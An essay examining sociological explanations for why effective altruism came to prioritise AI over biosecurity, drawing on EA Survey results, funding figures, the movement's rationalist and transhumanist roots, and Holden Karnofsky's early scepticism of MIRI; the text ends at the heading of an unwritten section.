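# Sociological explanations for effective altruism's turn toward AI over biosecurity

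## What shifted, and what a sociological explanation claims

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. It formed between about 2009 and 2013 around Oxford philosophers, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities. Its members drew on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that distance does not weaken the duty to help, and a typical early recommendation was the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets for people in sub-Saharan Africa. During the 2010s, many of them turned to dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently damage it. Advanced artificial intelligence and deliberately engineered pandemics were both among their main concerns. Effective altruists have mostly ranked AI first, and by the mid-2020s their largest funder, Coefficient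 Giving, was spending more than five times as much on AI as on biosecurity.

Critics attribute effective altruism's preference for AI over biosecurity to the movement's social history, such as the online circles it recruited from, its founders' early convictions and its members' ties to AI companies. Defenders reply that the quality of the arguments for working on AI doesn't depend on who first found them attractive. Much of the disagreement depends on how large the preference is, when it arose and exactly what the critics are claiming.

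### Terms and organisations

When effective altruists compare problems, which they call "cause prioritisation", they usually ask how important, neglected and tractable each problem is. Tractability means how much difference extra work would make. A problem can rank first without being the largest if hardly anyone else is working on it.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive now, longtermists give great weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Biosecurity is work to prevent and withstand dangerous pandemics, especially engineered ones. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists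 support for affordable respirators, ultraviolet light to disinfect shared rooms, genetic sequencing to detect pathogens, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Neither field depends on longtermism, since someone who expects a catastrophe within a few decades can want to prevent it for the sake of people already alive.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024, studied both AI and biological threats. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, has concentrated on AI. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* includes Bostrom's investigations, MIRI's early research and Singer's ethics among the movement's intellectual origins. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers. Coefficient Giving, called Open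 Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### How members rate the two causes

The fullest record of opinion in the movement is the EA Survey, which researchers have run in most years since 2014. Anyone who identifies with EA may answer, so the sample is not random. Since 2015 respondents have rated each cause on a five-point scale, from "I do not think any resources should be devoted to this cause" to "This cause should be the top priority", and they can give several causes the highest rating. The list of causes included AI from the start but biosecurity only from 2018, so the survey cannot show how the two compared during the first years of AI's rise.

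In 2015 global poverty clearly led. AI's average rating has climbed ever since, while poverty's fell for several years. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, AI ranked third and biosecurity fifth, with poverty, research on cause prioritisation and climate change also in the top five. Moss and Schmiess found in *EA Survey 2020* that AI had risen to joint second with cause prioritisation. Biosecurity was in the group behind, level with climate change and building the EA movement.

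The share of respondents who called biosecurity the top cause rose only from 4% in 2018 and 2019 to 6% in 2020, even though COVID-19 had by then been spreading for months. The larger change came between 2020 and 2022, when biosecurity's average rating rose steeply. In the 2022 survey, poverty, AI and biosecurity had roughly equal average ratings, and no cause had a clear advantage when each respondent's ratings of the three were compared.

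By 2024 AI had risen further and tied with global health and poverty for first place, while biosecurity's average had fallen since the previous survey. About 35% of respondents called AI a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty and 15% for biosecurity. The gap between AI and biosecurity therefore appears to have narrowed after the pandemic and then reopened, rather than widening steadily since 2020.

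The gap between 35% for AI and 15% for biosecurity overstates the difference in their support. Another 47% of respondents called biosecurity a near-top priority, so 62% placed it in the two highest categories, against about 70% for AI. An explanation therefore has to account for why effective altruists seldom put biosecurity first, since few think it unimportant. The 6% of 2020 and the 15% of 2024 also don't show that enthusiasm for biosecurity more than doubled, because the two figures may not be comparable. The 2024 figure is a share of respondents, who could name several top priorities. For 2019 at least, Rethink Charity had charted each cause's share of all the top-priority answers, which gives lower numbers.

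The survey's analysts offered explanations for these movements, but they are conjecture. Most causes other than AI and animal welfare received their highest ratings in 2020, and the analysts suggested that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a peak in EA funding had contributed. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, too late to affect answers given in 2020. The analysts also linked the later decline to reduced funds "from 2021 onwards" after trouble at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major EA donor, but FTX did not collapse until November 2022. The pandemic does fit the 2020 date, and both it and the war could have helped biosecurity reach its high point in 2022, but neither explains why AI also rose over those two years.

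Changes in who answers also make the survey averages harder to compare. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. Moss and Schmiess had already warned that averages can move because people who favour work on global poverty leave while longtermists join, without anyone changing their mind. Some people have changed their mind, though. In 2019, 42% of respondents told Rethink Charity that they favoured a different cause from the one they had favoured on joining, and most of these had moved away from global poverty. This is evidence about the turn away from poverty, but it does little to explain why those people chose AI more often than biosecurity.

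### Where the money went

The gap is wider in grants than in ratings. Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the money. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that the organisation gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. Coefficient Giving reports its own totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and its AI safety figure for 2025 is lower because the bulletin also counts a second fund.

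| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected for the full year | over $150 million by early autumn | periods differ |

Biosecurity funding also grew in these years. From 2024 to 2025 it grew by a slightly larger percentage than AI funding, and it had more than doubled again well before the end of 2026. But AI started from a much higher base, so the gap between the two budgets grew from $138 million to $286 million in a single year.

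The imbalance is fairly recent. In 2019, funders across the movement spent roughly $40 million on AI safety and $41 million on biosecurity. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the grants that Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, made between 2015 and 2021. The fit shows an average increase of only about $9 million a year, and the yearly totals varied too much to firmly rule out there being no trend (p = 0.11). The totals the organisation publishes for its whole history also suggest that the imbalance is recent. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gives more than $450 million for AI, and the biosecurity programme's figure is more than $260 million, a ratio of less than two to one. These running totals are incomplete, however, and may not cover the same period.

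In between, funding grew mostly for AI. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an independent tally built from funders' public grant records, shows that over roughly five years Open Philanthropy increased its spending on AI and spent about the same on other long-term causes. The public records lag, and for 2025 they may have lacked as much as half of the organisation's spending on catastrophic risks, so Coefficient Giving's own totals are the better guide for recent years. Still, the two sources are consistent: biosecurity spending was flat or fell until 2024 while AI spending grew, and after that both grew quickly.

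This timing is a problem for some sociological accounts. The movement's early recruits and its founders' convictions were already in place in 2019, when the two causes received about equal sums. Factors that stayed the same cannot by themselves explain why the ratio later changed to more than five to one. They might explain it together with something that did change, such as the number of projects worth funding. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the AI programme in its early years lacked both people and a clear idea of what to support. Grants for technical AI safety research alone then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

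The ratio of AI grants to biosecurity grants is a poor measure of how grave a funder believes each danger to be. Coefficient Giving encourages its AI grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. Both are expensive, so a funder who thought the two dangers equally grave could still spend more on the field with higher costs. The two fields have also become harder to separate. In *SecureBio*, the charity adviser Founders Pledge recommends a biosecurity group partly so that it can expand its work on the misuse of large language models, which could be counted under either field.

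Ordinary members do not seem to want such a lopsided split. When about 600 of them divided up an imaginary budget in the winter of 2023 to 2024, they gave AI 23% on average and all other existential risks together 16%. The second figure includes nuclear war as well as pandemics, so AI and biosecurity cannot be compared exactly. The results still suggest that there are two things to explain, a moderate preference for AI among thousands of members and a much stronger one in a single organisation's budget, and these may have different causes.

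At least recently, AI funding has not grown by taking money from the poverty budget either. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, and describes the increase as a one-off surge.

### Three claims of different strength

A sociological explanation attributes a group's belief to who its members are, how they are connected, and the status and incentives that come with the belief. Applied to effective altruists and AI, it can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

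The most modest claim is that social factors drew the community's attention to AI. Perhaps a future donor never met a virologist but lived among people who talked about machine intelligence. A historian could confirm this from letters, blog posts and guest lists. Few defenders of AI safety would object, because people learn of every problem through someone, and how they learned of it does not settle whether it deserved their attention.

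A stronger claim is that social factors made the community rank AI higher than the evidence warrants. Put another way, the claim is that a group with the same evidence but different friends, employers and donors would have ranked AI lower. A critic has to show roughly what ranking the evidence would support, and then that social influence, rather than an honest mistake or different values, explains the gap. Even then, AI might still deserve more than biosecurity. This would be the case if, for illustration, the evidence justified spending three dollars on AI for every dollar on biosecurity and social pressure raised that to five and a half.

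The strongest claim is that ranking AI above biosecurity is therefore unjustified. This is a debunking argument, which infers that people lack justification for a belief from how they came to hold it. It needs the further premise that the process that produced the belief was insensitive to the truth, or at least that the believers have no independent reasons that would justify it. It would not show that the belief is false, because AI could be the greater danger even if everyone who thinks so were merely copying their friends.

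Critics and their opponents sometimes confuse these claims. A defender who responds to the modest claim with arguments for AI risk has not addressed it. Evidence that donors and AI researchers were friends early on, which some critics document, is by itself enough to establish only the modest claim.

### The comparison that most critics had in mind

Most published criticism contrasts AI with global poverty, as does an article in MIT Technology Review that appeared shortly before FTX collapsed. In it, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who leads an institute for AI research outside the large companies, objects to putting billions of dollars into artificial general intelligence "while people are starving." Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, argues that a few funders with a particular ideology select, consciously or not, for the ideas that appeal to them. The article itself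 says that the movement's list of distant technological threats matches the research interests of many of its first members.

Biosecurity is on that list too. The article opens with Carrick Flynn, a former member of the Future of Humanity Institute who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with $11 million from a political committee that Bankman-Fried had set up. Flynn campaigned on pandemic preparedness, which the article presents as a pillar of longtermism that struck many voters as far-fetched even during a pandemic. Critics of this kind group AI and engineered pandemics together as the speculative concerns of wealthy technocrats, and contrast them with malaria. If they are right, their argument explains why effective altruists turned from the present poor to future catastrophes, but not why AI did better than biosecurity.

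Each proposed mechanism therefore also has to explain why members would favour AI over biosecurity in particular. In 2020, 71% of the movement's members were men and 76% were white, and the article treats this narrowness as a reason to distrust their choice of causes. Such a group may underrate poverty, but an engineered pandemic is about as remote from its members' daily lives as a hostile AI, so the figures alone give no reason to expect them to favour either one. The source of the donors' money is a more promising explanation, because people who made fortunes in software are more likely to know machine-learning researchers than epidemiologists, which would tilt them towards AI specifically. Longtermism is a harder case. In principle it raises the priority of both causes, but members who endorse it rate AI higher than other members do and rate biosecurity almost the same, so whatever spreads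 longtermism may help AI more.

The main rivals to sociological explanations are that forecasters came to expect powerful AI sooner, that governments became receptive to AI policy in 2023, that biosecurity specialists keep much of their work quiet for fear of instructing attackers, and that the collapse of FTX removed a donor with a marked interest in pandemics. These can be hard to separate from social influence even in a single person. Berger spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that he kept half expecting progress to slow down, and that with each year it didn't, continued rapid progress came to seem normal. His account suggests that he was responding to evidence, but he also changed his mind after years of working beside people who already took AI risk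 seriously.

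## Rationalist origins

Unlike Berger, several of the movement's founders were writing about human extinction before effective altruism had a name. Critics who trace the preference for AI to these origins point to the rationalist community, which grew from the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and to the transhumanists before it, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The connection is easy to document, but it is harder to show that it favoured AI over engineered pandemics, which many of the same people also feared.

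### From transhumanist forums to the first EA organisations

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, traced this history in two companion papers, *Effective Altruism* (2023) and *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). Her account begins with the Extropians, a mostly libertarian subculture that formed around Max More in the 1980s and wanted radical technology to arrive faster. By the late 1990s Nick Bostrom, David Pearce and others saw those politics as a liability and founded the World Transhumanist Association to make transhumanism respectable among academics. In 2002 another transhumanist, James Hughes, argued that the movement would win more support by stressing safety, fairness and a role for government.

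Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now MIRI, made a similar turn. In 2002, it asked for donations on the grounds that a smarter-than-human machine could solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger, so a small gift would do more good there than anywhere else. Effective altruists later compared charities in much the same way, by the good each dollar does. After 2002, Yudkowsky's aim shifted from creating superintelligence to making sure it would be safe.

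Bostrom supplied an argument that covered every kind of catastrophe. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed both superintelligent AI and engineered pathogens as possible causes of extinction. In "Astronomical Waste", published a year later, he estimated that colonising our local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He argued that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, because never colonising space would lose far more than any delay.

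This reasoning does not favour AI over biosecurity. If the future has value V and a project lowers the probability of losing it by p, the project is worth p × V, whether the threat is AI or a pandemic. Someone who accepts the argument still needs separate reasons to think that work on AI lowers the probability more than work on biosecurity does.

The ideas then spread through online forums. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote essays on reasoning and AI there before LessWrong opened in 2009. Felicifia, a smaller forum for utilitarians, was at least as important to the first EA organisations. Carl Shulman posted an agenda there in 2007 that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to present-day longtermism. Toby Ord informally launched Giving What We Can there the same year. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities,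 which at first included only those fighting poverty. Ord was then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and had been collaborating with Bostrom since at least 2004, and Bostrom helped create the new organisation's first logo.

Ord and William MacAskill formally relaunched Giving What We Can in 2009. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 and chose its name after a discussion on Felicifia. In February 2012 Ord, MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson set up the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella organisation for both. Beckstead had helped found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, and by 2011 was writing a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future. Several founders of the Oxford organisations therefore already cared about existential risk, so nobody had to introduce it from outside.

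Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell separately, in New York in 2007, and its staff and supporters later met the Oxford group and the rationalists on blogs and forums. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, so the movement's largest AI budget comes from the branch with the weakest roots in transhumanism. That budget came after Karnofsky changed his mind about AI.

### The public movement and its core

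Gleiberman observed effective altruists online for four years without taking part, opening no forum accounts and entering no private channels. She collected more than 12,000 texts and based her findings on 4,836 of them. Of these, 849 came from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. The others included web pages, grant records, tax forms, course syllabuses and podcasts from more than 233 organisations, and the personal sites of about 90 influential members. She read the texts for recurring themes and traced funding between the organisations. She also used web archives to recover deleted pages and see how organisations had changed their descriptions of themselves.

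She concluded that effective altruism has had two versions from the beginning. The "public-facing" version is about giving to proven charities for the global poor. The "core" version, which leaders and highly engaged members discuss among themselves, is mainly about existential risk and AI. Both versions use the same words, but with different meanings. Newcomers understand impartiality as caring about people regardless of where they live, while core members understand it as caring about people regardless of how far in the future they live. "Evidence and reason" suggests randomised trials to the public, but core members rely more on estimates of expected value, in which a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people can outweigh a certain but smaller benefit.

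Gleiberman argues that the shared vocabulary helps lead recruits from one version to the other. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a "funnel" that narrows from an audience with a casual interest to followers, participants, contributors and finally the core. Analysts of the 2017 EA Survey described poverty as the cause that newcomers relate to most easily, and AI as one that appeals more with time and exposure. MacAskill had already written in June 2012 that new members often started with poverty or animal suffering and then found the arguments about existential risk convincing.

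In some of the posts, people wrote openly about using poverty relief to attract others. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing on Felicifia as "Utilitymonster", told a high-school student that what became 80,000 Hours should talk in public about lives saved and let committed members hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it eventually drew more people into "the actual plot".

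Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, uses many of the same posts to argue that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and recruits. Gleiberman also describes a deliberate strategy, and calls progress through the funnel indoctrination, but she does not doubt that longtermists sincerely believe they are doing good. One of her sources, a member who had come for GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept longtermism and never felt duped. Another, a former employee of an EA organisation, was disturbed to hear colleagues describe poverty as a way to recruit people.

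### What a study of texts can establish

Gleiberman did not interview anyone because the Centre for Effective Altruism advises members to consult it before they speak to journalists or researchers, and she expected less candour in interviews than on the forums. Dated posts are also better evidence of the early history than recollections. MacAskill's posts from 2012 show what he was willing to write at the time, and they firmly support the modest claim that social ties drew the founders' attention to existential risk.

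The texts are weaker evidence of how common a view was, because Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, posts that moderators had recommended, and posts about outreach. Such a sample will contain many discussions of public image, but it cannot show how many members thought of poverty as bait. Utilitymonster guessed in 2011 that only 10 to 15 per cent of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk.

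Intentions are harder still to establish. The funnel document appeared six years after the Centre for Effective Altruism was founded, so it is poor evidence of the founders' original plans. The 2011 exchange records only one pseudonymous leader's advice. A post also cannot prove why its author moved from malaria nets to AI. Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, wrote in 2018 that the most involved people favour AI because they have better access to the arguments. Gleiberman interprets the same pattern as indoctrination. Interviews with people who joined, and especially with people who left, might have helped to distinguish persuasion from pressure, although their memories would also have been open to doubt.

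Much of the evidence for a hidden agenda was public from the start. In 2012, 80,000 Hours had a web page about the Future of Humanity Institute as a cause. Beckstead finished his thesis in 2013. Peter Singer's 2015 book on effective altruism, written for a general audience, ends with a chapter on extinction that includes MIRI's case for working on AI. Defenders can fairly answer that leaders discussed existential risk openly, and Gleiberman herself calls the agenda "hidden in plain sight."

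But those leaders did not give it equal weight everywhere. While Beckstead was writing about existential risk, he appeared in the press as a campaigner against poverty. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of AI safety charities, wrote in 2015 that people like himself should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces." The defenders' answer therefore rebuts the charge of a secret plan but not of uneven emphasis. It also doesn't refute the historical account, since people can openly discuss an idea that came to them from transhumanism.

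None of this distinguishes AI from biosecurity. Most of the frankest posts from 2011 to 2013 concern existential risk in general, a category that includes pandemics. Gleiberman usually treats AI safety and existential risk as a single agenda. She interprets concern about the safety of biotechnology, like concern about AI, as a respectable way to promote the technology. Her list of what core members spend money on includes a $5.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy for a biosecurity hub in Boston.

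One part of her account does suggest a difference, since she places pandemics near the entrance to the funnel, beside climate change and nuclear war, although she also counts biotechnology among the main causes of the core. Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, wrote in 2016 that biosecurity lay between malaria nets and AI in how obvious it seems, and that it might make a better public face for the movement than either. If newcomers could readily accept pandemics as a cause, a preference for AI would have been a clearer sign of belonging to the core. That would fit the survey results, in which many members rate biosecurity near the top and few put it first. But no one appears to have tested this, and members might give the same ratings simply because they judge AI the larger danger.

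### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a broader genealogy in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world, and cosmists hope that humanity will spread through space and merge with its technology. On its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents their paper as an answer to how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build it are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

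They therefore mainly criticize the ambition to build such machines. They extend the argument to people who fear the machines because, in their view, both groups expect a future in which superintelligence decides everything. Gleiberman's history supports part of this genealogy, since the same people took part in several of the movements.

But the label "TESCREAL" covers people with very different aims. The blogger Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (ozymandias 2024) describes it as a name for a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. The looseness of that connection limits how much a common ancestry can explain about any one of the beliefs. Ancestry also does little to explain why effective altruists turned toward AI over biosecurity. Transhumanists hope for indefinitely long lives, new senses and greater intelligence, and much of that would require advanced biotechnology.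 A tradition that prized both biotechnology and AI had reason to take the dangers of both seriously.

### LessWrong members in the EA Survey

In the 2019 survey, people with ties to LessWrong rated AI higher than other effective altruists did, as we would expect if rationalist origins still influence what members believe. Rethink Charity found that LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI the highest rating (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4), compared with non-members who were alike on the other characteristics in the model. For example, if 20% of non-members gave AI the highest rating, about 38% of comparable members would do so.

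LessWrong members also had about twice the odds of putting global poverty in a lower category. When respondents had to choose one broad cause, members were 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future. But these models explained little of the disagreement among effective altruists, including only 2 to 11% of the variation in ratings of individual causes. The analysts thought the associations were probably overestimated, partly because many of the characteristics in the models overlapped.

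LessWrong members also may not have come to effective altruism through the site. They may have joined it years later, perhaps because of an interest in AI. Rethink Charity did report results for some routes of entry. People who came through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of rating AI higher, and those who came through The Life You Can Save, the charity that grew out of Singer's work, had 2.3 times the odds of rating poverty higher. The route of entry is therefore associated with the causes people favour, but these figures cannot show whether an organisation changed its recruits' minds or attracted people who already agreed with it.

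The evidence on biosecurity is mostly indirect. Rethink Charity highlighted the associations in which the odds roughly doubled or more, and none of these linked LessWrong to biosecurity. Any such link was probably weaker than the one between LessWrong and AI, or too uncertain to stand out. In the 2018 survey, however, people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours rated both AI and biosecurity higher than others did.

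The two causes also seem to attract people with different beliefs. In 2019, when asked to pick only one broad cause, 85% of those who called AI a top priority chose the long-term future, compared with 55% of those who called biosecurity a top priority. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that, in the 2024 survey, people who rated AI higher tended to place more value on future digital minds and to be more willing to back projects with a low chance of a very large payoff. People who deferred more to mainstream experts tended to rate AI lower. Ratings of biosecurity had little relationship with any of these attitudes. Transhumanists were interested in digital minds long before EA existed, so the link between valuing digital minds and prioritizing AI is better evidence of a lasting transhumanist influence on AI in particular than Bostrom's list of risks,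 which included both dangers.

Still, recruiting from LessWrong did not by itself make AI the most popular cause. In one of the earliest EA Surveys, respondents had most often first heard of the movement through LessWrong, friends or Giving What We Can, but the most popular cause was poverty. In later years, 80,000 Hours brought in a growing share of newcomers.

### Why these origins might favour AI

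Transhumanists feared both AI and biotechnology, but they expected greater benefits from superintelligence than from anything else. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. If that is right, making AI safe would also help with pandemics, whereas better vaccines would not help control a hostile AI. Transhumanists therefore have a reason to put AI first even if the two dangers are equally likely. This reasoning depends on a prediction about what superintelligence could do, which people can accept or reject regardless of its origin.

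Unlike Bostrom's institute, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked only on AI. Yudkowsky was also the most influential writer on LessWrong, where readers who came for essays on clear thinking learned about the risk from AI, an organisation working on it and a way to donate. In an early survey of effective altruists, LessWrong was a leading source of members and MIRI was the fourth-largest recipient of donations. No comparable blog introduced its readers to pandemics and to a charity working to prevent them.

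Biosecurity, by contrast, was already a profession. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* describes a field with its own debates about research that could serve both peaceful and military purposes, and with legal scholars who specialise in them. Gleiberman lists the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative among the core's favoured recipients, and both are older than effective altruism. A member who wanted to prevent pandemics could join an existing centre, a university department or a public health agency, while someone worried about superintelligence in 2005 had very few such options.

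In the directory of organisations at the end of Gleiberman's discussion paper, more than forty entries have AI in their stated purpose, and the oldest, MIRI, dates from 2000. Only seven mention pandemics, and all date from 2020 or later. The directory is not a census, and it includes large companies such as OpenAI. It also understates interest in biosecurity, because it leaves out people who took jobs in established institutions. But it shows that effective altruists and their allies built much of AI safety themselves, while in biosecurity they mostly joined a field that others had built. People tend to be attached to what they have built, and a community may give more status to someone who founds a research group than to someone who takes a junior post at a public health institute.

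That social mechanism is plausible and applies to AI in particular, but the same facts can also support the preference on its merits. Effective altruists look for neglected problems, and the lack of an established profession is evidence of neglect. To show that attachment or status also contributed, a critic would need to find that members favour AI more than their own estimates of scale, neglectedness and tractability imply. None of Gleiberman's texts makes that comparison.

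Rationalist origins can more easily explain members' opinions than the movement's spending. In 2019, AI already ranked above biosecurity in the EA Survey, but spending on the two was still about equal.

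## The early convictions of founders and funders

Members can rank causes as they like, but a few people decide how a foundation spends its money. Open Philanthropy deliberately worked this way. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who led it in its early years, explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that its process gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers in choosing both causes and grants. Those views are therefore an obvious starting point for critics who suspect that early convictions put AI ahead of biosecurity.

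### How early views spread

Founders hire the first staff, often people they know, and the staff look for grants to make in fields they understand. Grantees write introductory courses and reading lists, and career advisers rank the world's problems. Newcomers learn which problems matter from these courses, lists and rankings. Some then take jobs in the favoured fields and propose new projects to the same funders. Someone who joins ten years later finds a ranking that hundreds of people seem to have reached independently, although many of them learned it from the same few sources.

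Inheritance of this kind could explain a gap that opens long after the founders made up their minds. Suppose AI and biosecurity start with equal budgets, and each year's grants generate enough new projects for the AI budget to grow by 40% and the biosecurity budget by 10%. After five years, AI would receive 3.3 times as much, though nobody's convictions had changed. These growth rates are invented, and the real budgets changed less smoothly. One field can also grow faster because its projects are better. The mechanism also needs an initial tilt towards AI, so the founders' beliefs matter.

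### What Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom thought

*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile account by the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), treats longtermism as an outgrowth of a movement first concerned with poverty and farm animals. In a 2023 interview, 80,000 Hours introduced Ord as perhaps the prime mover of effective altruism between 2007 and 2013, and said his early work was on the ethics of global health and poverty. But both he and MacAskill were already interested in existential risk by 2012.

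Ord compared AI and pandemics in a conversation with MacAskill, EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, said AI was probably the largest risk, and guessed that the risk from biotechnology was a half or a quarter as large. MacAskill objected that people in Swiss bunkers and on nuclear submarines would survive even a terrible pandemic. Ord agreed that a biological catastrophe would probably not be an existential one, but pointed out that the Soviet Union had worked on weaponizing smallpox and Ebola.

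Ord also said that effective altruists were investing too little in biosecurity. He thought other considerations could outweigh a twofold or fourfold difference in the size of the risks. Far fewer members worked on biosecurity, so good opportunities were probably still open, and someone with the right background could easily be several times more useful there than in AI safety. If members had copied Ord, more would have moved into biosecurity. But his estimates date from 2018, and he may have thought differently a decade earlier.

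MacAskill was for some time sceptical that the present is a "hinge of history", a period with unusual influence over the long-term future. That doubt weakens the case for urgency about both AI and engineered pandemics. According to Ord, Bostrom's interest in human extinction came partly from John Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*. In 2002 Bostrom listed both AI and engineered pandemics among the possible causes of extinction, but *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought him a wide readership, was about AI.

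The founders' stated views thus amount to a moderate preference for AI, but members of the early network made a more one-sided case to outsiders. Karnofsky described it in a personal essay, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). People he met from 2007 onwards told him that reducing existential risk was the best way to do good. He did not know which threats were realistic or whether governments were already dealing with them, and AI was the only strong candidate for a neglected danger that anyone seemed to offer him. He was recalling this years later, but it bears on biosecurity more directly than Bostrom's list does, because he would later help decide between the two causes and had heard AI promoted long before biosecurity.

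### Karnofsky's years of doubt

In 2007, acquaintances including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman were introducing Karnofsky to the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI. MIRI's central concern was what Karnofsky calls the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a powerful AI system objectives that match human values. He found the subject fascinating and agreed that nothing guaranteed such a system would be friendly, but he did not accept the case.

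But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's reasoning, so he looked at who endorsed it and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He inferred that computer scientists had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. He also thought MIRI's staff overestimated their own abilities, since they took seriously the possibility that they would build a general AI well before anyone else.

His doubts were narrower than the later story of a converted sceptic suggests. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think giving money to MIRI would accomplish much. In the comments, he complained that arguments for focusing on existential risk sounded as if they would be equally convincing whatever the facts were.

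Karnofsky also refused to give in to what he called "Pascal's Mugging", in which the imagined stakes are so vast that they seem to justify giving money even though nobody has any real idea how likely the event is. Nick Beckstead, who later became his colleague and housemate, replied that a voter in an American swing state may have a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be reasonable. An effort with the same chance of lowering existential risk by 1% would reduce it by one in a billion on average, and Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve that. Karnofsky answered that he had no basis for putting MIRI's chance of success above any particular threshold, however low.

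The investor Peter Thiel also supported MIRI. He gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it received in the year before a 2011 conversation, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011). One convinced donor thus supplied more than a third of the income of the organisation that did most to promote the idea. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, defended MIRI in an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) released, citing a Google developer who had told an Oxford conference that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky thought that some of MIRI's work was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet.

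In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which was later renamed MIRI. He imagined that it had built a superintelligence and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that its goals were safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody has been able to test them in practice.

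Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build "tools" than "agents". An agent calculates which action would best serve a goal and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but only displays the result, as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool and that MIRI had scarcely considered building AI this way. He also thought it more than 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI would prove irrelevant, perhaps because more specialised programs would change the world first. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and conceded many of its points, especially those about the organisation's past competence.

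Karnofsky doubted that a particular charity could help, or that anyone could usefully prepare so early. These doubts did not imply that AI was harmless, and his forecast for a supposedly safe superintelligence was much gloomier than MIRI's. He did not compare AI with pandemics.

### What changed his mind

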